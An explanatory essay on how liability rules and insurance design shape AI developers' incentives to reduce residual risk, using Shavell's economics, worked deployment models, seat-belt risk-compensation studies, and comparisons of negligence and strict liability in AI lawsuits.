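# Liability and Insurance Designs That Keep AI Developers Exposed to Residual Risk

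## Liability, insurance and moral hazard: the basic ideas

Tort liability requires a person or company that harms someone to compensate the victim, usually with money. With liability insurance, an insurer takes on that payment in return for a regular fee, called a premium. Together they determine how much of an accident's cost is borne by whoever caused it, and so how much that party gains by preventing the next one. Economists developed the theory mostly with drivers, factories and surgeons in mind. Scholars now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) companies, especially frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

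A developer can make harm less likely by testing a model before release, filtering its answers and monitoring how customers use it. Residual risk is the expected harm (the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability) that remains after these measures. If other people pay for that harm, the developer has little reason to reduce it further, or to hold back from releasing the system more widely once a safeguard has made each use somewhat safer.

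### What liability does

The standard economic account of liability comes largely from the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell. In the simplest model in his *Liability for Accidents* (2008), an injurer spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h occurs with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The socially optimal level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who must pay for all the harm bears this same total cost, and so chooses the optimal level out of self-interest. An injurer who cannot be made to pay bears only x, and so spends nothing on care.

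Courts apply two basic liability rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, it pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care.

Compensating victims is a weak justification for liability on its own. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary accident insurance compensates people much more cheaply. He concludes that the case for liability must rest in large part on the incentive it gives people to reduce risk. If an AI developer could cause harm and have the victims paid without any effect on its own finances, liability would be an expensive way to transfer money.

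### What insurance changes

In practice, insurers make most liability payments. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calculates from earlier data that insurers paid about $61.0bn of the $65.2bn in liability payments in the United States in 1990 (roughly 93.5%). American physicians typically carry virtually complete cover against malpractice claims, according to Danzon's *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice* (1985).

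Many people once considered this arrangement improper. Shavell quotes an earlier author's judgement that liability insurance would have been "unthinkable" at the start of the nineteenth century, and notes that the Soviet Union banned it outright. Critics objected that insurance would weaken the law's deterrent effect. Economists call this problem moral hazard, which means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else will bear part of the loss.

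Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traces the phrase "moral hazard" to the nineteenth-century fire insurance trade, where it meant a mixture of bad character and temptation that a prudent insurer should detect and refuse to cover. Kenneth Arrow brought it into health economics in a 1963 article on medical care. He had learned the phrase while working in insurance as a young man, according to Grignon, Hurley and colleagues in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*. Arrow had asked why the market did not offer people complete cover, and in 1968 Mark Pauly replied that complete cover might not be desirable. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history, quotes Pauly's argument that patients who use more care when insured show "rational economic behavior", since the cost of the extra care falls on everyone else who buys the policy. Arrow accepted that full insurance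 is no longer the best arrangement when the insurance itself changes what people do. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, and Bengt Holmström, in an article of the same year, then developed the theory of contracts for cases where one side cannot observe the other's care.

Arrow and Pauly were writing about what happens after the bad event, when an insured patient is already ill and chooses how much treatment to have. Grignon and colleagues distinguish this "ex post" moral hazard from the "ex ante" kind, which changes the chance that the event happens. Ex ante moral hazard has drawn less attention in health economics, partly because no policy covers the pain of an illness, so few people will be careless about their health just because their bills are covered. Liability insurance lacks this deterrent because the injury happens to a third party, and an insurer that pays the damages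 may remove most of the loss the injurer would otherwise have borne. For an AI developer, ex ante moral hazard would mean less thorough testing before release, and ex post moral hazard might mean slowness in withdrawing a faulty model.

The size of this effect is an open question. Baker argues that economists exaggerate the influence of real insurance on behaviour and undervalue what insurance does for the injured, and that politicians have used the idea to justify cutting protections for the sick and the poor. Shavell is also relaxed about liability insurance, but his reason is that insurers notice the problem and write policies that keep some pressure on the customer. They can set a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the insured pays before cover begins. They can ask for coinsurance, a fixed percentage of each loss that the insured pays alongside the insurer. They can also inspect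 customers and charge the careful ones less. Knowing that an AI developer has insurance therefore tells us almost nothing about its incentives unless we also know what the policy leaves it to pay.

### Care and activity

A developer can change its risk through its care, meaning how safely it acts, and its activity, meaning how much it does. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrated the distinction with motorists. A driver's speed and attention are matters of care, while the number of miles driven is a matter of activity. Even a driver who takes every sensible precaution may occasionally hit a pedestrian, so each additional mile adds some expected harm. Likewise, a shipping company affects the risk of oil spills by how it handles its tankers and how much oil it ships.

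For an AI developer, care includes testing, filters, monitoring and security. Activity is the scale of use, meaning how many customers have the model and how many tasks they give it. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains per unit of activity after the developer has taken care. A company that halves the risk per use but triples the number of uses raises the expected harm by half. When a safety measure itself prompts the extra risk-taking, the effect is called risk compensation, and it can offset part or all of the measure's benefit.

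Insurers can often observe a customer's activity more easily than his care. For example, it is easier to count the miles he drives than to judge how well he drives, and Shavell thinks the same is true in most fields. Trout (2026) makes the same point about AI in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, arguing that even a crude premium based on a company's size and the scale of its deployment will rise as the company does more. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, so he has an interest in the market's growth, but his argument does not depend on that interest.

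### Who pays for a loss

Liability rules and insurance policies can be compared by asking who pays when a loss of size L occurs. Every dollar of the loss belongs to one of three layers, so L = R + I + U.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R | Retained layer | The part of the loss that the developer pays from its own funds |
| I | Insured layer | The part that an insurer pays |
| U | Uncharged layer | The part that neither the developer nor its insurer pays |
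| q | Pricing accuracy | The share of a change in expected insured losses that shows up in the developer's premium, from 0 to 1 |
| θ | Exposure share | The share of any change in expected harm that shows up in the developer's own costs |

Victims bear the uncharged layer, or taxpayers do if a government steps in. The layer can arise because the law imposes no liability, for instance under a safe harbor, a legal rule that removes or reduces liability for those who meet a stated standard. It can also arise because no court can act, or because the company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award.

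Suppose a developer causes a loss of $100m. Its insurance policy has a deductible of $10m and a policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, of $50m. The developer pays the first $10m and the insurer pays the next $50m. The developer owes the remaining $40m but has only $25m left. The retained layer is therefore $35m, the insured layer $50m and the uncharged layer $15m. The split depends on the size of the loss. With the same policy and assets, the developer would bear all of an $8m loss, while most of a $5bn loss would be uncharged.

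The retained layer counts in full towards the developer's incentives. The uncharged layer counts for nothing. The insured layer counts only so far as the premium moves with the risk, which is why the exposure share is

θ = (R + qI) / L.

A developer with full cover still pays its insurer a premium, which may be large. If the premium is flat, meaning that it doesn't change with the developer's safety choices, then q is zero and the payment gives the developer no reason to act differently. θ therefore excludes money that the developer would have paid anyway. Because insurers can observe activity more easily than care, the same policy can have a low q for safeguards and a much higher q for the scale of deployment.

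### A worked example

In a simple hypothetical example, a developer faces a possible loss of $100m. A $3m safeguard would cut the probability of that loss from 10% to 6%. Expected harm would fall from $10m to $6m, and this $4m reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so it is worth having. The remaining $6m is the residual risk.

The developer makes a different calculation. Installing the safeguard lowers its expected payments from its own funds by 4% of R. It also lowers the insurer's expected payments by 4% of I, of which a fraction q comes back to the developer as a cheaper premium. The developer's gain is 4% of (R + qI), and it buys the safeguard only if

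0.04 × (R + qI) ≥ $3m, that is, if R + qI ≥ $75m.

With a loss of $100m, the exposure share has to reach 0.75.

| Developer's position | R | I | U | q | θ | Gain from safeguard | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, solvent, fully liable | $100m | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | $4m | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | 0 | $100m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Full cover, premium follows risk exactly | 0 | $100m | 0 | 1 | 1 | $4m | Yes |
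| Mixed layers, as in the $100m loss above | $35m | $50m | $15m | 0.5 | 0.6 | $2.4m | No |

The uninsured developer with enough money to pay buys the safeguard because it keeps the whole $4m saving. The developer with full cover at a flat premium would gain nothing from the safeguard, so it doesn't spend the $3m. The third developer has as much insurance as the second but still buys the safeguard. This is Shavell's answer to the claim that insurance must undermine the law. In the mixed case, the insurer would have to pass on four-fifths of any change in expected claims (q = 0.8) for the developer to break even on the safeguard.

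A developer with a low exposure share is more likely to adopt cheap safeguards than expensive ones. A measure with the same effect that cost $0.5m would need a θ of only 0.125. At a middling θ, the developer skips safeguards that cost nearly as much as they save, so it stops too early. If it can adjust its safety spending gradually, it will stop when one more dollar prevents 1/θ dollars of expected harm. At a θ of one half, it leaves undone work that would prevent almost two dollars of expected harm for each dollar spent.

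The second row also costs the developer money. An insurer that expects no safeguard must charge at least $10m for full cover. If the developer could prove that it had installed the safeguard, the premium could drop to $6m, and its total bill, including the safeguard, would be $9m. Moral hazard thus costs the developer $1m here, so both the developer and the insurer have a motive to find contract terms that reduce it. They have no such motive to reduce the uncharged layer, because the people who bear it are not parties to the contract. Shavell's defence of a free market in liability insurance depends on this difference. He assumes at first that injurers pay for all the harm they do, and he allows that regulation may be justified when they cannot pay or when they escape being sued.

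### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores reputation, insurers' overheads and risk aversion. Concern for reputation usually leads developers to take more care than θ alone would predict. A developer with full cover at a flat premium might still buy the safeguard for fear of losing customers after an accident. Trout doubts that this fear is strong enough. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole industry, and he expects a comparable AI accident to do the same, so each company would benefit from its rivals' caution but prefer that they pay for it.

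Insurers charge premiums higher than expected claims because they have to pay staff and hold capital in reserve. These overheads give a developer some reason to keep more of the risk itself, which would raise R.

Risk aversion means preferring a certain cost to a gamble with the same average cost. A risk-averse developer would give a large retained loss more weight than its expected value, and might buy the safeguard with R + qI somewhat below $75m. Leaving out risk aversion matters less for large companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats firms as typically risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average. Many still buy insurance, partly because insurers are good at handling claims and preventing losses.

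## When safety measures lead developers to take more risk

The $3m safeguard in the worked example above cut the probability of a loss and changed nothing else. In practice, a developer whose product has become safer may offer it to more customers or allow uses it previously refused. Total harm can then rise even though each use is safer.

Whether this extra risk-taking matters depends on who pays for the remaining harm. A developer that pays for all of it will expand only as long as the extra benefit exceeds the extra harm. If it pays for only half, it will expand past that point. A small model shows how large the difference is.

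### A model of deployment

Let a be the scope of deployment, in millions of users. The developer's benefit, in millions of dollars, is Ba − a²/2. With B = 10, the first users are worth about $10m per million, and each further million is worth about $1m less than the one before, because the keenest customers sign up first. Each million users cause expected harm of h, of which the developer pays θh, where θ is the exposure share. Safeguards are free in the model, which excludes any benefit to customers beyond what they pay.

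The developer adds users until the benefit of the next million, B − a, has fallen to the charge for them, θh. It therefore chooses

a = B − θh,

or no deployment at all if θh is greater than B. A safeguard lowers h, so a rises. This is risk compensation in its simplest form.

Total expected harm is the scope multiplied by the harm per unit:

H = ha = Bh − θh².

Total harm H rises with h until h reaches B/(2θ), then falls. When θh exceeds B/2, making the technology slightly safer therefore increases total harm, because a very risky product has few users and a modest improvement can multiply their number.

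The net result for everyone, W, is the benefit minus the whole of the harm, including the part the developer does not pay for:

W = Ba − a²/2 − ha = ½(B − θh)(B − (2 − θ)h).

The derivative of W with respect to h is θ(2 − θ)h − B. A safer technology makes the net result worse when this is positive, that is, when h is above B/(θ(2 − θ)). But the developer deploys only if h is below B/θ. When the developer pays for all the harm (θ = 1), both limits equal B, so no value of h lies between them and the developer's response to a safeguard never makes the net result worse.

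The table shows one safeguard under full exposure and another under half exposure, with B = 10 and money in $m.

| θ | Harm per million users (h) | Users, millions (a) | Benefit | Total harm | Developer pays | Others bear | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 32 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 1 | 9.5 | 18 | 9 | 9 | −8.5 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 3 | 25.5 | 42 | 21 | 21 | −16.5 |

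Under full exposure, total harm rises by half, from $16m to $24m, but the expansion is worth having because the benefit grows by $14m and the harm by $8m. A regulator who watched only total harm would wrongly think the safeguard had failed.

Under half exposure, the safeguard again makes each use safer, and the developer triples its user base. Its own profit rises from $0.5m to $4.5m, so it would pay up to $4m for a safeguard that leaves society as a whole $8m worse off. A safeguard that cut h below about 8.7 would improve on the starting net result, and one that cut it below about 6.7 would make the net result positive. Total harm would return to $18m only when h had fallen from 18 to 2.

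The range of h in which a small safety improvement makes the net result worse widens as exposure falls:

| θ | Range of h, for B = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 0.9 | 10.1 to 11.1 |
| 0.75 | 10.7 to 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 to 20 |
| 0.25 | 22.9 to 40 |

Every range in the table starts above 10. Above that level, even the first users cause more harm than benefit, so the best scope is zero. The perverse result therefore occurs only when nobody should deploy the product and the developer deploys it anyway because it pays for only part of the harm.

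Withholding safeguards would be a poor response to risk compensation. With h at 14, a fully exposed developer would not release the product, and the net result would be zero. A developer that paid for none of the harm would deploy to all 10 million users whatever the safeguards, and the net result would be −$90m. It would show no risk compensation only because it could not expand further. Raising θ improves the net result at every step. Legal caps, safe harbors and flat insurance premiums can all push θ below 1, as can insolvency, which leaves nothing to collect.

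If customers gain more from the product than they pay for it, the assumption about them has the opposite effect and makes expansion look worse in the table than it is. In the half-exposure case, the safeguard would improve the net result only if each million users gained more than $4m beyond what they paid.

### What full exposure takes for granted

The result at θ = 1 is reassuring, but it rests on several assumptions.

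The developer has to know h. Suppose it is fully exposed and h is 8, as in the first row of the first table. It installs a safeguard that it believes will halve h to 4, but that only cuts it to 7. It expands from 2 million users to 6 million. The benefit and the harm are both $42m, so its net result falls from $2m to zero. Had it judged the safeguard correctly, it would have stopped at 3 million users, with a net result of $4.5m. The developer bears the loss from its mistake, and will correct the mistake if accidents happen often enough to reveal it. Trout expects frequent accidents to leave competing firms little room for overconfidence, but he lists overconfidence among the biases he sees in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups. If the harm is a rare catastrophe that has not yet happened, a developer may go on trusting a weak safeguard for a long time.

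Damages also have to equal the harm for each kind of harm. A safeguard may reduce only the harm the developer pays for, which a model with a single θ cannot show. Suppose that h is 8, of which 4 falls on customers who can sue and 4 on strangers who cannot trace their losses to the developer. The developer deploys to 6 million users, and the strangers lose $24m. A filter then cuts the customers' part to 2 and does nothing for the strangers. The developer expands to 8 million users, and the strangers lose $32m. The net result improves from −$6m to zero, but the safety measure leaves the strangers $8m worse off. Fraud is a plausible example, because a developer may learn to protect its subscribers from bad advice before it learns to protect the people some of those subscribers cheat.

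The expansion leaves nobody worse off only if compensation reaches the victims. In the first example, victims suffer $24m of harm instead of $16m, and come out even only if they receive the extra $8m. A fine paid to the state would restrain the developer just as well but would leave victims with the loss. If claimants and courts also spent a dollar on legal costs for every dollar paid out, the low end of the estimates Shavell cites, the extra $8m of harm would bring another $8m of costs, more than the $6m gain from the safeguard.

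A court can make a developer pay damages for a death, which preserves the developer's incentive to take care but cannot compensate the person who died. If the expansion causes more deaths, some people are worse off even at θ = 1, and justifying it requires weighing their lives against the benefits to others. A separate problem arises when a loss exceeds the developer's assets, because the developer then avoids part of the charge and θ falls below 1.

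### Racing for market share

Competition can undo the result even if all these conditions hold. Suppose that two identical developers are both fully exposed, and that every million users one of them gains also takes $4m of business from the other. Call this amount s. Each developer counts s as a benefit, so it deploys to

a = B + s − h.

For the two developers together, s cancels out, since what one gains the other loses. The net result per developer is therefore still Ba − a²/2 − ha, which now works out as

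W = ½[(B − h)² − s²].

With s = 4, the race costs each developer's part of the market $8m whenever h is 10 or less, compared with choosing scope on the merits. At h = 8, the net result is −$6m, whereas a developer without a rival would have produced $2m. A safeguard that cuts h to 6 still helps, because it raises the net result to zero.

The race also makes safeguards counterproductive when h is between B and B + s, or 10 and 14 in this example, even when developers are fully exposed to the harm. If h falls from 13 to 11, each developer expands from 1 million users to 3 million, total harm per developer rises from $13m to $33m, and the net result falls from −$3.5m to −$7.5m. Without a race, neither developer would have released a product with h above 10. To cancel the effect of the race, each would have to pay h + s per million users, which is more than the harm they cause.

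Competition can also make individual products safer or less safe. Trout's review of the economic literature on this effect distinguishes accidents that injure a firm's customers from those that injure outsiders. If customers can see how safe a product is, firms may compete on safety, and may even spend too much on it when rival products are close substitutes. When the products are poor substitutes, each firm behaves more like a monopolist and tends to spend too little. More competitors can also reduce safety research that a firm must pay for up front, since each firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

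Customers' choices protect outsiders much less, because outsiders aren't buying anything. Trout thinks a race for market share among frontier developers is unbalancing their research spending. He therefore thinks liability and insurance can help more where the victims are outsiders, especially in large, rare accidents.

### Evidence from road safety

Theory does not determine the size of risk compensation. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) explain that a driver who acquires an airbag may keep all the extra safety, give up some or all of it by driving faster, or even end up less safe than before. Researchers have been trying to measure drivers' response since the 1970s.

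The best-known study is by the economist Sam Peltzman, who examined American car safety rules in 1975. In the 1960s the federal government required manufacturers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), fewer vehicle occupants died but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and Peltzman tentatively suggested that better-protected drivers drove more "intensely".

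Critics soon challenged Peltzman's statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, judged the conclusions unwarranted and pointed to data that Peltzman had not considered. Peltzman's method depended on predicting deaths without the rules, but *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for deaths over time and found them too unstable to support predictions. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

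Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used a cleaner test, which looked at deaths among people outside cars. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths in these groups should rise with belt use. They collected data on belt use and traffic deaths for all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when nearly every state adopted a belt law, at different times.

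People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths would mislead. Cohen and Einav instead used the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11. Each additional percentage point of belt use saved an estimated 136 lives a year. Deaths among people outside cars showed no statistically significant change. Cohen and Einav could also reproduce some earlier findings of risk compensation, but these disappeared once they accounted for people buckling up more where driving is dangerous.

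They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, still well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Drivers taking more risk when belted might account for part of the gap, but there is no sign of this in deaths outside cars.

The finding held up with 22 more years of data. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original estimates, extended them to 2019 and used newer methods that allow a law's effect to differ between states and over time. The stronger kind of law was associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Their main estimates show no effect on people outside cars, but some alternative versions show more deaths in this group, as Peltzman would have predicted. When they gave more populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed a rise in states that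 moved from the weaker law to the stronger one. Two versions that used the logarithm of the death rate also showed a rise. One was for the stronger law and lost statistical significance once the data ran to 2019. The other was for the weaker law, under one of the newer methods.

Evidence on other devices is less favorable. Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. However, their sample contained only 16 accidents with a possible injury and 16 with an evident injury or worse, compared with 614 that caused only property damage. Early engineering estimates suggested that an airbag reduces the chance of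 injury by about 20%, which would be hard to detect in so few cases. The study therefore cannot show whether drivers offset the whole safety benefit or a moderate benefit remained.

Racing drivers seem to offset more of the benefit of safety measures, perhaps because extra speed is worth more to them. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safety changes, on average, left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Drivers responded more to changes that made an accident less likely to kill. In American stock-car racing, a 2010 study described by the Fraser Institute found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries, but accidents per race increased. Racing drivers bear much of the harm from their own crashes, so they may be content to accept more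 crashes in exchange for fewer injuries, though spectators and track workers may see it differently.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most road-safety research cannot identify how drivers respond, because it relies on police reports of crashes and so omits the trips on which a safer car or a more careful driver avoided one. They regard studies of whole states or countries, such as Cohen and Einav's, as more credible but able to answer only a narrow set of questions. Peltzman has conceded much of the criticism of his own study, calling it "a primitive piece of work" in an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He adds that his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases.

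This evidence suggests that risk compensation occurs in some settings and is usually partial. Seat belts, the best-studied case, save lives with little sign of added harm to others. But these findings don't show how large the response would be in an AI company. A driver who starts wearing a seat belt can drive a little faster but has limited time to drive, while a company can quickly multiply its users and does so deliberately when the expected profit is high enough.

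### How safeguards open the way to wider release

Several frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Each company tests its model against its framework and releases the model more widely when it judges the safeguards sufficient. A better safeguard can therefore permit a release that the company would otherwise have delayed or restricted to a few customers.

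This framework is sensible as a safety rule, and it poses no problem in the model when the company pays for all the remaining harm (θ = 1). In each release decision, the company chooses a based on its estimate of h. Full liability gives it good reason to make that estimate carefully and to hold back when the safeguard is weaker than it looks. If it pays for only part of the remaining harm, it can approve a release whose total harm exceeds its benefit without breaking any of the framework's rules.

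The frameworks show how offsetting could happen but do not measure it. Measuring it would require the expected harm per use with and without the safeguard, and the scope the company would have chosen without it. Companies do not usually publish that scope and may never have worked it out. As a partial substitute, Cohen and Einav's approach suggests tracking harm to people whom a safeguard does not protect, such as victims of fraud by users the developer's filters fail to catch. If a new safeguard for subscribers led to wider release, and losses among these unprotected people then grew, that would be evidence of an offset.

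Incident reports alone cannot show whether each use of an AI system has become more dangerous, because, like police crash reports, they record failures and leave out the uses that went well. A rise in incidents after a release could mean that each use had become more dangerous or that there were more uses, and only usage figures can distinguish the two.

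## Negligence, strict liability and who bears the harm that remains

Liability insurance covers a loss only if the law makes the developer pay for it. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, a response to a draft California report on frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that a company that expects to escape liability has no reason to insure against harming others. Forcing it to buy a policy would help little, because the premium would no longer reflect the risk.

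Strict liability with no cap on damages is the simplest baseline. If courts measure harm correctly, every victim sues and the developer can pay, the uncharged layer U is zero and an uninsured developer has an exposure share θ of 1. Under negligence, U includes some harm even when courts apply the rule perfectly.

### What each rule leaves uncharged

Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that happen anyway. Its residual risk falls entirely into U, and its θ for that risk is zero. Shavell showed in 1980 that careful drivers who will never have to pay for hitting a pedestrian weigh only their own enjoyment when deciding how far to drive, so they drive too much. In a business, the effect works through prices. Careful taxi drivers have no accident costs to recover, so competition holds fares down to the cost of the ride and passengers take too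 many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected harm to pedestrians, so demand falls.

An AI subscription can be too cheap for the same reason. Suppose that reasonable care in the deployment model above, with B = 10, costs almost nothing and cuts expected harm from $8m to $4m per million users. The table compares the rules, with dollar amounts in $m.

| Rule | h | θ | Users, millions | Benefit | Total harm | Developer pays | Others bear | Net result |
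|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, so no care | 8 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 0 | 80 | −30 |
| Negligence, applied perfectly | 4 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Negligence, but a careful developer still pays for a quarter of the harm | 4 | 0.25 | 9 | 49.5 | 36 | 9 | 27 | 13.5 |
| Strict liability | 4 | 1 | 6 | 42 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 18 |

Most of the improvement in this invented case comes from care, which both rules encourage. Strict liability adds another $8m because it stops the developer from signing up the last 4 million users, who would bring $8m of benefit and $16m of harm. The third row allows for judges' mistakes and for developers who settle cases they might have won. Both give a careful developer some reason to limit its scope.

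Strict liability has its own weakness when victims can also reduce the risk. If the law compensates every victim who takes due care, victims have no reason to cut back on activities that expose them to harm. Shavell proved that no rule based only on each side's care and the harm done can give both sides the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. This matters much more for a company that connects more and more of its systems to the internet than for people caught in an epidemic, who can do little to avoid it.

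### How American law treats harm from AI

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) is a primer for developers and policymakers on what developers might owe if their models caused large-scale harm. Its first author, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product" and therefore also subject to product liability.

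The first lawsuits mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot was a product and let the case go ahead. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its chatbot encouraged him and that the company squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week to launch ahead of Google. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on a single day that November.

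OpenAI told the Raine family that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps, and that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that its model's behavior had been impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they were careful. If that defense succeeds, the family bears the whole loss, and the developer pays only its legal costs.

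Product liability would shift less residual risk to developers than its reputation as a strict rule suggests. In many design claims, courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, much as they would in a negligence case. The strictest branch covers individual items that left the factory with a flaw, whereas a fault in an AI model is present in every copy. Product liability also applies only when someone sells or distributes the product, so it does not cover harm from stolen models or models a company uses only internally.

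California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling mass casualties and similarly severe harm, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Under the bill, a developer that took reasonable care would still have paid nothing for the harm that remained.

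### Weil's case for strict liability

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities they class as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that courts should treat frontier AI development in much the same way. Under the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Weil thinks that training and deploying frontier models clearly meets the second condition because it takes enormous computing power, and he expects the dispute to be about the first.

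Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts look for a specific precaution the defendant should have taken. If a frontier model does harm through behavior that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, no such precaution exists. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway. Weil and Arnold compare this to a carbon price, because the company pays in proportion to the harm and decides for itself how to reduce it. Regulators cannot tax AI risk in advance because they cannot measure it, but Weil and Arnold expect that courts will usually be able to trace harm to a particular system afterwards. Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. Trout also finds that insurance reduces harm best when liability does not depend on fault.

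Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent, however careful the developer was. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites Lord Reid's 1951 remark in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. He thinks a developer that told a jury it could do nothing about its model's dangerous behavior would invite punitive damages.

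In the deployment model, both seem partly right. When h is 14, the best scope is zero, so a jury that understood the figures would find any release unreasonable. Negligence could therefore prevent the perverse cases described earlier, in which a better safeguard makes the net result worse. When h is 4, releasing to 10 million users brings $50m of benefit and $40m of harm. A jury weighing the release as a whole would probably accept it, even though stopping at 6 million would have been better. Negligence is therefore much better suited to judging whether a product should be released at all than to deciding how many people should have it.

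The "common usage" test also creates a problem for Weil. Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to build models with dangerous capabilities, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. Strict liability might then lapse just as total harm was growing. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) rejects this part of the test. His taxi example suggests that common activities need strict liability too, because negligence does not limit the number of rides.

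### Proof of causation

A negligence claimant must prove that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Weil argues that this is a heavy burden when nobody can trace what happened inside the model. In the earlier worked example, a $3m safeguard cuts the probability of a $100m loss from 10% to 6%, so leaving it out is careless. But if the loss then occurs, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is only 40%. With no other evidence, a court that required the victim to show that the carelessness was more likely than not the cause would reject every such claim, so the developer would skip the safeguard and pay no damages.

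If the court instead presumed causation once the victim had proved carelessness, a developer that left out the safeguard would face $10m in expected damages, so it would install the safeguard. Strict liability gives a smaller but sufficient incentive, because the safeguard saves the developer $4m.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts will do something like this. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that when an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Judges also relaxed the rules of proof for asbestos victims. His examples weaken Weil's objection, but it still applies wherever a judge insists on the ordinary standard.

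Even under strict liability, a victim has to show that a particular developer's model was involved. Companies that run a model on their own servers can keep records of its use. If a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. The developer can therefore lower its θ by choosing the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence limits this temptation because a jury can count an unjustified release against the developer, whereas strict liability has no such check.

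More broadly, he worries that either kind of liability discourages developers from investigating risks, since their findings may become evidence against them. So he wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' safety work before harm occurs.

### Misuse, lost benefits and losses without a remedy

Misuse is the hardest case for a general rule of strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one user becomes able to steal cryptocurrency. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay merely for releasing a model that teaches well. Similarly, courts have generally refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable because the danger comes from how buyers use the gun. But thieves can rarely pay for what they take, so if the developer owes nothing, most of the loss becomes part of U.

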